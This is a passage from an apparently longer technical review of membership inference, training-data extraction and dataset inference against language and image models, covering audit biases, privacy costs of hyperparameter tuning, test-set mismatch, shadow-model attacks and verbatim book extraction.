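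The library's other method is for audits that train the model only once. The attacker may skip records it is unsure about, and the auditor tries different numbers of guesses. In a demonstration with artificial scores for 2,000 canaries, Melis and colleagues pick the number of guesses that gives the highest ε, 5.36. Dorseuil and colleagues found the same practice in two earlier single-run audits, and correcting for it lowered the bounds by 13% to 34%.

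Mitchell and colleagues also take the highest μ over many thresholds on the same scores. But they only consider thresholds that put at least 30 canaries on each side, which excludes the noisiest estimates. With 3,000 canaries in each group, chance alone changes μ by about 0.13 at the most extreme threshold allowed. A useless attack will therefore usually have a μ somewhat above zero, but far below the 1.35 they treat as concerning. They also report μ without converting it to ε, so their results depend less on the shape of the curve at very low FPRs.

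This approach works well for comparing canaries or spotting a large leak. An auditor who wants to refute a developer's claimed guarantee still needs held-out canaries or a correction for the search over attacks and settings.

### Publishing the model that looks safest

The bias reverses when a developer audits many versions of a model and publishes the one with the lowest attack accuracy. Suppose the attack's true accuracy is 55% on each of 20 versions, and the developer measures it with 400 guesses per version. Each measurement has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the lowest of the 20 is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the true accuracy. The published version's measured accuracy will therefore average about 50.3%, although it leaks as much as the others.

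A 95% confidence interval for that version alone would also be misleading, because its upper limit is about 54.4%, which is below the true accuracy. A Bonferroni correction for 20 versions raises the limit to about 57.3%. The developer could also test the chosen version again on new records, where the average result would be 55%.

In practice the versions differ somewhat, so choosing the one with the lowest result gives some real benefit. Suppose their true attack accuracies vary with a standard deviation of one point around 55%. The lowest of the 20 measurements will then average about 50.0%, and the true accuracy for that version will average about 54.3%. Choosing that version reduces the attack's true accuracy by about 0.7 points on average, but the measured reduction is about 5 points.

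Developers have good reasons to compare versions of a model by measured leakage. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that following common advice for tuning DP-SGD, such as using larger batches and more training steps, makes models more useful but increases their measured leakage, even when the proven ε stays the same. It recommends setting limits on both the proven ε and the measured leakage, and tuning within them. A developer who does this should reserve some canaries for auditing the final model.

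### The privacy cost of tuning

Searching for the best settings can itself leak private data. A privacy proof for DP-SGD normally covers one training run, but if the developer trains many versions on the private data and publishes the best, the choice of version also depends on that data.

Papernot and Steinke (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that even the value of one setting can reveal information about the training data. They trained a simple classifier without differential privacy on 40 artificial points. Raising one setting, the penalty for points on the wrong side of the dividing line, reduced accuracy on the original data. After they added eight outliers, accuracy was highest when the penalty was about 8. Anyone who learned that the developer chose 8 could therefore infer that the outliers were in the data. The example is artificial, but it shows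 that developers cannot assume tuning is harmless for privacy.

Making every run differentially private limits what each run leaks, but the leaks can add up over repeated runs. Suppose each run has an ε of 0.1 and produces a poor model with probability 50% if Alex's record is in the data and 45.2% if it is not. The developer always does ten runs and publishes the best model. The published model is poor only if all ten are, which happens with probability 0.098% with Alex's record and 0.036% without it. The ratio is 2.7, so the whole procedure has an ε of at least 1. Papernot and Steinke show that, in the worst case, the privacy loss from a fixed number of runs grows in proportion to that number.

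They reduce the cost by making the number of runs random:

1. The developer draws the number of runs from a suitable distribution and keeps it secret.
2. For each run, the developer picks settings at random from a list and trains a model with differential privacy.
3. The developer publishes only the best model.

With one such distribution, the logarithmic, the whole search has an ε of at most twice that of a single run, however many runs it does on average. If the average is still ten runs in the example with Alex, the developer will do only one run about 27% of the time, so a poor model no longer means that ten runs all failed. The ratio falls from 2.7 to about 1.15, which corresponds to an ε of 0.14. However, the developer may have to publish the result of a very short search.

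These limits apply to δ = 0. For methods like DP-SGD, Papernot and Steinke found that accounting for tuning may double or even triple the privacy parameter. They suggest stating the guarantees for both the final run and the whole search. Their proof does not cover a developer who looks at each result before choosing the next settings. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) reduces the privacy loss from tuning by using a random part of the data to tune and extrapolating the best settings to the full dataset.

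#### Does tuning leak in practice?

Pradhan and colleagues tested whether attacks can detect the extra leakage. They fine-tuned image classifiers using settings chosen either on the training data itself or on separate data from the same source. They trained the final model on the same data in both cases, then compared how well membership inference worked. They repeated the comparison without differential privacy and with ε = 8 and ε = 1 for the final run. The attacker did not know the chosen settings.

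Most of the paired results were nearly equal. Three statistical comparisons, all for models without differential privacy, suggested more leakage from tuning on the training data, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the proven limits for tuning are probably loose, but they warn that failing to find evidence of extra leakage does not show that there is none.

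There are several reasons to take that warning seriously. The correction they used is conservative, which makes a small real difference easier to miss. Their attacks also stayed well below the theoretical limit on the differentially private models, so the attacks may have been too weak to detect a little extra leakage. The developer tuned only the learning rate, the batch size and, for private models, the limit on gradient size. The two datasets came from the same source, so they would often lead the developer to similar settings. And the comparison averaged over many records, while Papernot and Steinke's example depends on a few outliers.

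The result is decent evidence that ordinary tuning adds little average leakage to fine-tuned image classifiers when the settings stay secret. It doesn't justify quoting the final run's ε as a guarantee for the whole search. Pradhan and colleagues also did not test generative models.

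## Why do attacks on large language models so often score near chance?

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran the usual membership inference attacks on Pythia, a family of open language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The attacks mostly did no better than chance. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, code and other text. The Pile has its own test set from the same sources, so Duan and colleagues took members from the training set and non-members from the test set.

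Besides the plain loss attack and a reference attack, which uses a second language model for comparison, they ran three others. The zlib attack divides the text's loss by its compressed size, because ordinary, repetitive text compresses well. Min-k% uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The neighbourhood attack compares the text's loss with the loss of slightly altered copies.

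On the largest model, the AUC over the whole Pile was between 0.51 and 0.56. Of the seven kinds of text tested separately, only computer code from GitHub ever gave an AUC above 0.6.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that training leaves little trace of any single text, because developers train these models on a huge amount of data and go through it only about once. In a separate family of models trained for several passes over smaller datasets, the AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes. If this explanation is right, most texts have some real protection, but a text that occurs many times in the data has less.

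The other explanation is that members and non-members overlap. In a typical non-member from PubMed Central, a library of medical papers, 41% of the seven-word sequences also occur somewhere in the training data, so the model has trained on much of the "non-member" too. A near-chance result is then weak evidence about whether the model has memorised the content, because the two groups the attack has to separate are almost the same. GitHub doesn't fit this explanation well, since it had the most overlap (77%) and also the highest AUC.

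A third possibility is that the attacks were too weak. None of them used shadow models, and LiRA had already succeeded on a small GPT-2 model where the loss attack failed. If weakness is the main reason, the near-chance results are not evidence of privacy.

### How the choice of non-members changes the result

The next table shows two of Duan and colleagues' attacks on the 12-billion-parameter model. The members are Wikipedia articles in every row, and only the non-members change.

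| Wikipedia non-members | AUC, loss attack | AUC, reference attack |
|---|---|---|
| From the Pile's test set | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| From the test set, with at most 20% overlap | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Written after the training data was collected | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The second row seems to confirm that overlap was hiding a real signal. But keeping only the non-members with little overlap also selects texts that are unlike the training data, and those would be harder for a model to predict regardless of what it had memorised. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and advise other researchers not to filter their test sets this way. We can't determine from this experiment how much of the increase comes from removing the overlap and how much from choosing unusual non-members.

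The third row matters because many earlier studies used dates to build their test sets. When a developer does not publish a list of the training data, researchers can use old articles as members and articles from after the model's release as non-members. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of this research, reports that studies using such test sets reached AUCs of up to about 0.8. But old and new articles differ in other ways, so an attack can succeed by detecting how old the text is.

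*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how serious this problem is with attacks that never use the model. On WikiMIA, a popular test set of Wikipedia articles, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. Guessing "member" whenever an article mentioned no date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%, and a simple classifier that only counts words identified 94.7%.

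Blind attacks, which don't use the model, beat the best published result on all eight test sets in the study, including some whose designers had tried to remove differences between members and non-members. One set compared physics, maths and computing papers posted on arXiv in February 2023 with papers from March 2023, and certain words still helped to tell them apart. March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a computer vision conference, because OpenAI released GPT-4 that month and the conference had its deadline then. The blind attack was only slightly better on this set, with a true positive rate of 2.7% against 2.5%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

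The comparison is a little unfair to the published attacks, because Das and colleagues trained their word-based classifiers on labelled members and non-members, which most of the published attacks did not have. An attack that loses to a blind attack may therefore still find something in the model, but we can't tell from the test set whether it does.

#### When a test set hides a leak

Mistakes in the test set can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose a news agency's story about Alex appears on thirty websites. The training data includes 29 of the copies, and the last one ends up in the test set as a non-member. If the model has memorised the story, the attack will give that copy a high score, and the auditor will count this as an error. In general, if a share q of the non-members have near-copies in the training data and score just like members, an attack with an AUC of A on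 the other non-members will have a measured AUC of

(1 − q) × A + q × 0.5

With A = 0.7, the measured AUC is 0.60 when q = 50% and 0.52 when q = 90%. In a sense the attack's failure is correct here, since adding a thirtieth copy barely changes the model. But the model has still memorised Alex's story, so the failure doesn't help Alex.

The opposite problem arises when the candidate text differs slightly from a member. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each member with a random one. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, the reference attack flagged fewer than 1% of these altered members. An auditor whose version of a document differs slightly from the one in the training data may therefore miss it, even though the two versions share almost all their private information.

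A mismatch between members and non-members can also raise or lower the AUC. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched the two groups on quality, date and vocabulary, then replaced the members with unmatched ones from the same source. For web pages about mathematics, this raised the loss attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the zlib attack's by 0.31. So an auditor can't correct for a mismatch by assuming it always helps the attack.

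### Attacks with 128 shadow models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, used LiRA to test whether a strong attack would do better on realistically trained models. They trained more than 4,000 language models of the GPT-2 design, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a large collection of web text. The largest training sets had about 50 million texts, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier work with strong attacks. For each experiment, they drew every training set at random from a pool twice its size, which avoids the problem with dates.

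They first tested how many shadow models LiRA needs. On a model with 140 million parameters, its AUC rose from 0.59 with four shadow models to about 0.68 with 128, and adding more hardly helped. The choice of score mattered just as much. The AUC was 0.68 using the model's loss, but 0.58 using its logits (the raw numbers from which it computes probabilities). An auditor who had used the logits might have concluded that the model leaked very little.

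In the main experiment, each model trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio given by a well-known rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. LiRA used 128 shadow models for each.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
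| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack's AUC was above chance on every model but never reached 0.7, and it didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues have no firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters, though they suggest that small differences between training runs and the rule they used to set the amount of data may contribute.

In this experiment the larger models also had more training data, so the table mixes the effects of model size and data size. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the TPR at a fixed FPR rose steadily with size. When they kept the model at 140 million parameters and varied the data from 50,000 to 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends of the range. A larger model can memorise more, but with enough data it tends to memorise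 less of any particular text.

Repeated training had a much stronger effect:

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC after one pass | AUC after more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 1.1 million | 0.628 | 0.744 after two |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.573 | 0.797 after ten |
| 140 million | 500,000 | 0.604 | 0.944 after three, close to 1 after thirteen |

The 44-million-parameter model is the most useful comparison. Hayes and colleagues also trained it for one pass on twice as many texts, which takes as much computation as two passes on the smaller set, and the AUC was only 0.620. The attack was the same, and only the repetition and the number of different texts changed, so this result supports the first of Duan and colleagues' explanations.

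### Decisions that flip with the training seed

An AUC of 0.7 is an average over many texts, and Hayes and colleagues also looked at individual ones. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed, a starting number that determined the order of the texts in training. They attacked every copy using the same 128 shadow models and recorded how often the decision about each text changed between copies.

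They measured this with the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen copies lead to different decisions. If the attack calls a text a member in a share p of the copies, the flip rate is approximately

2 × p × (1 − p)

It is zero if the attack always makes the same decision, and about 0.5 if it says "member" half the time.

The attack's AUC barely changed from copy to copy, averaging 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007. Its decisions on individual members were much less stable. At an FPR of 2%, its decisions on 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, as it flagged each of these members in roughly 41% to 59% of the copies. Including members with a flip rate of at least 0.4 raises the share to 39.8%. At an FPR of 0.1%, where an attacker would be more confident, about 15% of the correct "member" decisions were still indistinguishable from coin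 tosses.

One likely reason is the order in which the model trains on texts. In a separate test, Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were easier to detect than earlier ones, which the model had partly "forgotten". A new random seed can move a text from the end of training to the beginning.

Their conclusion that the attack provides no reliable knowledge about whether these texts were in the training data seems too strong. Suppose the attack flags Alex's text in half of the models trained on it, and would flag it in only 2% of models trained without it. The decision on a member is then a coin toss, but a "member" flag is still 25 times as likely if the text was in the training data. Whether this is true of a real text depends on how often the attack flags it in models trained without it. The 127 copies can't show this, because they all trained on the same data.

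This instability also means that an audit of a second model trained on the same data with the same settings may misjudge which people are exposed in the released model. The experiment used far less data than developers normally would for a model of that size, so its percentages may not hold for ordinary training.

### Newer attacks and larger tests

Other researchers have tried to improve attacks that need no shadow models, and so take less computation, or to test them more widely. In *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2025) ran most of their eleven attacks in 5,760 settings each. They varied the source of the texts, their length, how they were cut, the random seed and the model. The models came from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. Most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52.

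A minority of settings gave an AUC above 0.55, including single results of 0.81 and 0.92 for an attack called ReCaLL. Chen and colleagues suggest that these outliers explain why some earlier studies reported success. Some of the outliers may be luck, because the smallest test sets had only 100 members and 100 non-members, and a useless attack will exceed 0.55 on a set that small about 11% of the time. But luck can't explain an AUC of 0.92, and outliers became more common in larger models for most attacks, so there is probably also a real effect. That effect could be memorisation in certain kinds of text or a difference between the members and non-members.

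*Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) introduces CAMIA, an attack that uses how the model's loss changes through a text instead of only its average. On Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, its gains in AUC over the loss attack were small. Both attacks reached 0.57 on arXiv papers and were close to 0.5 on general web pages. CAMIA's best result was 0.85 on GitHub code, compared with 0.81 for the loss attack. But a blind attack that ignored the model reached 0.79 on the same code, so the test set accounts for much of that success. Tao and Shokri's refinement of RMIA is the stronger kind of attack because it uses reference models.

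In OLMo-Detect, the widest recent comparison, Shi and colleagues ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using the matched test sets described above. A blind word-counting classifier had an AUC within 0.02 of chance on every source. The old zlib attack did best overall, with an average AUC of 0.68, but it reached only 0.59 on texts from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

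The exception was a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, where the more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.88. Shi and colleagues considered whether the number of times each text occurred in the training data could explain this, but some web pages occurred nine times and had an AUC of only 0.62. They conclude that the type of data matters more than the stage of training, although they don't show why these problems are so easy to detect. An auditor who tested only web pages would have missed this leak.

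Their figures may be somewhat too high, because they also removed non-members that shared many 13-word sequences with the training data. Duan and colleagues found that a similar filter raises the AUC, and a classifier that only counts words can't fully rule out this effect.

### The same model with and without a document

The best way to separate the explanations is to train a model twice and change only whether a document is in the data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to this with the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data, the order in which the model trained on it, and the model at intermediate points. This allowed the following experiment:

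1. Banaei and colleagues collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites. They matched the two documents in each pair by source, length and how well the model already predicted them.
2. They tossed a coin for each pair to decide which document went into the training data.
3. They re-ran the model's second training stage, which covers 50 billion tokens, and replaced 0.135% of the tokens with the chosen documents. Everything else stayed in the original order.
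4. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had gone through the same stage without the new documents.

The main comparison used 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not yet trained on. A search of the whole training set ruled out any candidate that shared a passage of 40 or more words with it. The chosen document in each pair then appeared in the training data once.

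A single pass of training on a document raised its average log-probability by 0.022 per token compared with its partner, making each token about 2% more probable on average. Attacks without a reference model could barely detect this difference, and their AUC stayed within 0.07 of chance. When Banaei and colleagues used the institute's model as the reference, the AUC rose to 0.767.

A rough calculation shows why the reference model makes such a difference. Suppose the average log-probability per token has a standard deviation of 0.5 across documents because some texts are easier to predict. If training on a document raises its average by 0.022 and the scores follow bell curves, the AUC will be 0.51. If subtracting the reference model's score reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, the same increase gives an AUC of 0.78.

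No real attacker would have such an exact reference. But a model that the institute trained on the same data in a different order recovered 92% of the exact reference's advantage over chance, for an AUC of about 0.75. An attacker could train a similar model if the developer had published the data and the recipe. The model from just before the second stage, which anyone can download, was a much worse reference.

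This experiment suggests that one training pass leaves only a faint trace of most texts and that the usual attacks are too weak to find it. Overlap is unlikely to be the main cause here, because the documents had no long passages in common with the training data and the attacks without a reference still did badly. Overlap still makes results hard to interpret, especially when the same personal information appears in many documents.

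Even the exact reference rarely identified a document with confidence, and its TPR was only 3.8% at an FPR of 1% with one threshold for all sources. This was partly because training on some arXiv papers made the model better at predicting other arXiv papers. Papers it had never trained on gained 0.042 per token, more than the effect of membership. The TPR rose to 16.5% with a separate threshold for each source, and to 31.4% with a further adjustment for how predictable each token was. Banaei and colleagues added these refinements after planning the study, so an independent test might give lower figures.

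The trace also depended on how often a text was repeated and how long ago the model had trained on it. For arXiv papers that appeared up to 32 times, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, and the attack began to identify most of the papers at an FPR of 1% between four and eight copies. Documents from the first 4,000 of the stage's roughly 24,000 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. This suggests that texts from much earlier in pre-training would be even harder to detect, although the experiment did not test them.

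It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest models. Hayes and colleagues trained their models on 20 tokens per parameter, while the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had trained on about 4,000 per parameter before its second training stage. More data per parameter should reduce the need for memorisation, but a larger model has more room for it. Neither study ran a strong attack on a model with much more than a billion parameters.

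### Why fine-tuned models are easier to attack

Fine-tuning changes most of the conditions that make pre-trained models hard to attack. The dataset is small, developers often train on it several times, and it is the last data the model trains on. Often the attacker can also use the original model as a reference, as Mitchell and colleagues did.

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports attacks on a small Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) fine-tuned on clinical notes. The paper's own attack, which concentrates on tokens that the model finds hard to predict, had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.88 over three training runs. Even the plain loss attack, which scored at most 0.53 on most of the Pile, reached 0.74 to 0.81.

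The three runs used the same notes, settings and division into members and non-members, and differed only in the training seed. Every attack had its highest AUC on the run with the default seed, by about 0.06 to 0.07. An auditor who tested only one of the other runs would therefore have got a noticeably lower estimate of how much this kind of fine-tuning leaks.

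## Can a model resist membership inference and still reveal its training data?

It can, in at least two ways. A model may reproduce a few training texts at length even if attacks barely beat chance on the average text. Many texts by one person may also together reveal what no single text does.

### Extraction of memorised text

The usual test for extraction splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix. The tester gives the model the prefix and generates a continuation by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the continuation matches the suffix exactly, it counts as a verbatim extraction.

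Many services pick tokens partly at random, so one prompt can lead to different continuations. Probabilistic extraction measures how often the exact suffix would appear. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = Pr(token 1 | prefix) × Pr(token 2 | prefix and token 1) × … × Pr(last token | everything before it)

One pass through the model gives the probability of each token in the suffix, so the tester doesn't have to sample thousands of continuations. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the probability p of generating the exact suffix is about 0.5%, or about one in 200 attempts, which is very high for a sequence that long.

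Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured p for passages throughout 200 books, using 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. Cooper and colleagues chose half of the books at random and picked the rest to include both popular and obscure titles. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and tried to extract the second half of each window (the suffix) from the first. The table shows how much of two novels lay within suffixes that had at least a given p.

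| Model | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books were much closer to *Sandman Slim*. But Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole first *Harry Potter* book from a six-token prompt. The only other text they had to supply was the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter.

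A membership attack's average accuracy can be close to chance even when a model reveals some of its training data. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. Suppose an attack identified all of those passages as members and called every other text a non-member. On a test set split evenly between members and non-members, its accuracy would be 50.3%. This figure is only a calculation, because Cooper and colleagues ran no membership attacks on the model.

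More fundamentally, the two tests can disagree because membership inference measures the difference that one record made, while extraction measures whether the model can produce the content, wherever it came from. Cooper and colleagues tried to extract *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. They could extract only a few famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. An attack that classified this book as a non-member would be right, even though the model can reproduce parts of it.

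Cooper and colleagues checked their method by running it on books published after Llama's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix came near their lowest threshold of 0.1%, so a successful extraction is strong evidence of memorisation. A failed extraction is only weak evidence against it, because a longer prefix may succeed. With prefixes of 50 tokens, they could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and with 800 tokens nearly 80%. All of these models simply continue a text, whereas a chat model may refuse to repeat one, and its refusal does not show that the text is absent from its weights.

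Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that a German court found a copy of song lyrics in ChatGPT, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to recognise a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward.

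In 2023, researchers showed that diffusion models can generate near-exact copies of training images. Such copies seem to be rare. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) consider them far too infrequent to affect their estimates of how much of a dataset a model trained on. More recent work on image models has focused on detecting the use of whole collections in training, including images that the model never reproduces.

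### Does a successful membership attack predict extraction?

Hayes and colleagues also compared LiRA with extraction. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently classified as members of a 140-million-parameter model's training data, of which 713 were members. They then used the first 50 tokens of each text as a prefix and calculated the probability that the model would generate the next 50. Even for the most extractable member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating the correct continuation at least once.

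A text can therefore be detectable without being extractable. Training can make a text slightly more probable, which LiRA can detect, and still leave it extremely improbable. But the experiment provides little evidence about texts that are extractable yet hard to detect, since it covered only the texts that were easiest to detect. The model was also small and had trained on each text once, so it probably had little verbatim text to extract.

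Membership signals can also help an attacker extract text. Chen and Shokri (2026) observe in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* that greedy decoding often fails because of one or two tokens. In their example, the training data contains "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given the first three words, the model produces only zeros. If the first digit is corrected to 1, the model continues correctly as far as the 6, and after one more correction it completes the number. They count the corrections needed, k, in a suffix of n tokens, so verbatim extraction is the case where k is zero.

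Their attack, membership decoding, makes such corrections without knowing the answer. At each step, it favours the token whose probability is highest relative to its probability under a reference model. Suppose the target model gives a common word 40% and the true word 30%, while the reference model gives them 45% and 1%. Greedy decoding would pick the common word, but membership decoding picks the true word because it is 30 times as probable under the target model as under the reference model.

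The attack recovered some ten-token suffixes that greedy decoding had missed and that needed one or two corrections. The attacker needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens, a reference model that splits text into the same tokens, and the true beginning of the document, which was more than 100 tokens long in the experiments. Chen and Shokri report that around 90% of training sequences are partially memorised. That figure doesn't measure the share at risk, because a model can also guess many tokens of an ordinary sentence it never trained on.

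### Adding up weak signals

A model can leak in a second way even if it reproduces nothing. Suppose an attack on single documents has an AUC of 0.52, and one author's 1,000 documents are either all in the training data or all outside it. The attacker can add up the documents' scores to infer which, as with the patient who had 16 images.

If the scores of members and non-members follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are d apart, then

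AUC = Φ(d / √2)

An AUC of 0.52 corresponds to a gap d of only 0.071 standard deviations between the mean scores of members and non-members. Adding m independent scores multiplies the gap by m but the standard deviation by only √m, so the means are then √m × d standard deviations apart. For 1,000 documents, this is 2.24 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.94.

| Documents | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
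|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 47% |
| 10,000 | above 0.9999 | above 99.99% |

The calculation depends heavily on independence. Some authors write in a way that any model finds easy to predict, which raises all of their scores together whether or not the model trained on them. If the scores of any two documents by an author have a correlation of ρ, the factor √m shrinks to

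√(m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ))

If the correlation ρ between documents is just 0.01, 1,000 documents give an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.94, and adding more documents can't raise it above 0.69. Emails in the same thread, or versions of the same article, are probably much more strongly correlated.

### Was this person's writing in the data?

*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) tested aggregation on fine-tuned models. The attacker has some of a person's writing, but none of the documents the developer used for fine-tuning. The attacker scores each document with the original model as the reference, as Mitchell and colleagues did, and averages the scores. This can work because a model that trains on someone's emails also gets better at predicting that person's other emails.

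Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model on some users' writing and left other users out for comparison. The attack's AUC was 0.88 for 136 Enron email senders, 0.66 for 2,839 news sites (each counted as one user) and 0.56 for 5,194 Reddit users. Each Enron sender supplied a larger share of the data, and their names and signatures make their emails distinctive. When the researchers inserted a ten-token phrase into all the comments of certain Reddit users, the AUC for those users rose to 0.65.

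Adding documents improved the attack less than it would have if the documents were independent. For news sites, the AUC was 0.62 with one article and 0.68 with fifty. Fifty independent articles would have given about 0.98, so the real ones helped only as much as two or three independent articles would have. Fine-tuning on news probably makes some sites easier to predict even if their own articles were left out, and averaging over more articles from the same site can't remove that difference.

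### Was this dataset in the data?

An author who has both published and unpublished work can avoid much of this problem, because the two sets share the author's style. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, propose the following test:

1. The author supplies published texts that the developer may have used and similar private texts, such as rejected drafts, that the developer cannot have had.
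2. An arbiter with access to the model's losses calculates 52 membership scores for every text.
3. Using part of each set, the arbiter fits a formula that weights the scores so as to separate published texts from private ones.
4. The arbiter applies the formula to the remaining texts and checks whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

Maini and colleagues tried their test on Pythia, the model family on which Duan and colleagues' attacks on single documents had mostly failed. With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts from each of the Pile's 20 parts, the test detected the training data every time. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The test gave no false positives when both sets came from held-out data. The significance threshold of 0.1 would by itself allow one in ten innocent developers to be wrongly accused, though many of the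 p-values were far below it.

*CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2025) adapted the collection test to eight diffusion models. These models learn to remove noise from images and tend to do it slightly better on images from their training data. On single images, the best of four existing attacks had an average TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 1%. At the same FPR, the collection test detected the use of 1,000 training images in 25% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. For the easiest model, 70 images were enough. The test could succeed even when the developer had used fewer than half of the images in the collection.

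Hiding token probabilities doesn't necessarily prevent such tests. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that fine-tunes the model on part of the suspected dataset and measures how much its output on the rest changes. The change is larger if the model had already trained on the data. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also presents a method that needs only the model's text output, but it can fail if the developer trained the model on less than half of the dataset.

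#### The need for comparable non-members

Aggregation amplifies every small difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to training. Suppose editors polish an author's articles before publication, and this alone raises their scores 0.071 standard deviations above the drafts' scores. With 1,000 articles, the test would reach an AUC of 0.94 against a model that had never trained on any of them. Maini and colleagues' check for false alarms could not detect this problem because it compared two halves of the same held-out data.

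In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfectly matched drafts cannot prove a model trained on an article. Once a newspaper publishes an article, other sites quote and discuss it. A model that trained only on those sites may still assign the published version a higher probability than the draft. The newspaper would then be wrong to accuse the developer of training on its article. A privacy risk may remain, though, because the model may have learned from the other sites what the article disclosed.

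Some researchers generate the missing non-members. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains a language model on the author's texts to write new endings for them, then tries to correct for the remaining differences between real and synthetic text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested this approach on sets the size of a typical AI benchmark and found that it was right in only 12 of 32 cases. The approach missed nearly all of the data that the tested models had trained on, because the real and synthetic texts were too easy to tell apart without using those models. The mismatch largely disappeared when the generator was trained on much more text.

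Łapacz and colleagues had more success with images. They use a different type of image generator to make a variation of each suspected image, and pass the originals through part of the same generator so that both sets carry similar artefacts. They estimate what share of the originals the model being tested was trained on. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the estimate was off by about six percentage points on average. But they left out the case where the true share is zero, so the results don't show how often the method would lead to accusations against a developer who had used none of the images.

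Zhang and colleagues recommend planting random canaries instead. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. If the model never trained on the number, it is equally likely to have any rank among the billion possible numbers, so the chance that it is among the 1,000 the model ranks as most probable is at most one in a million. Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim extractions as proof that a model trained on the text, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by accident.

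### One document or one person?

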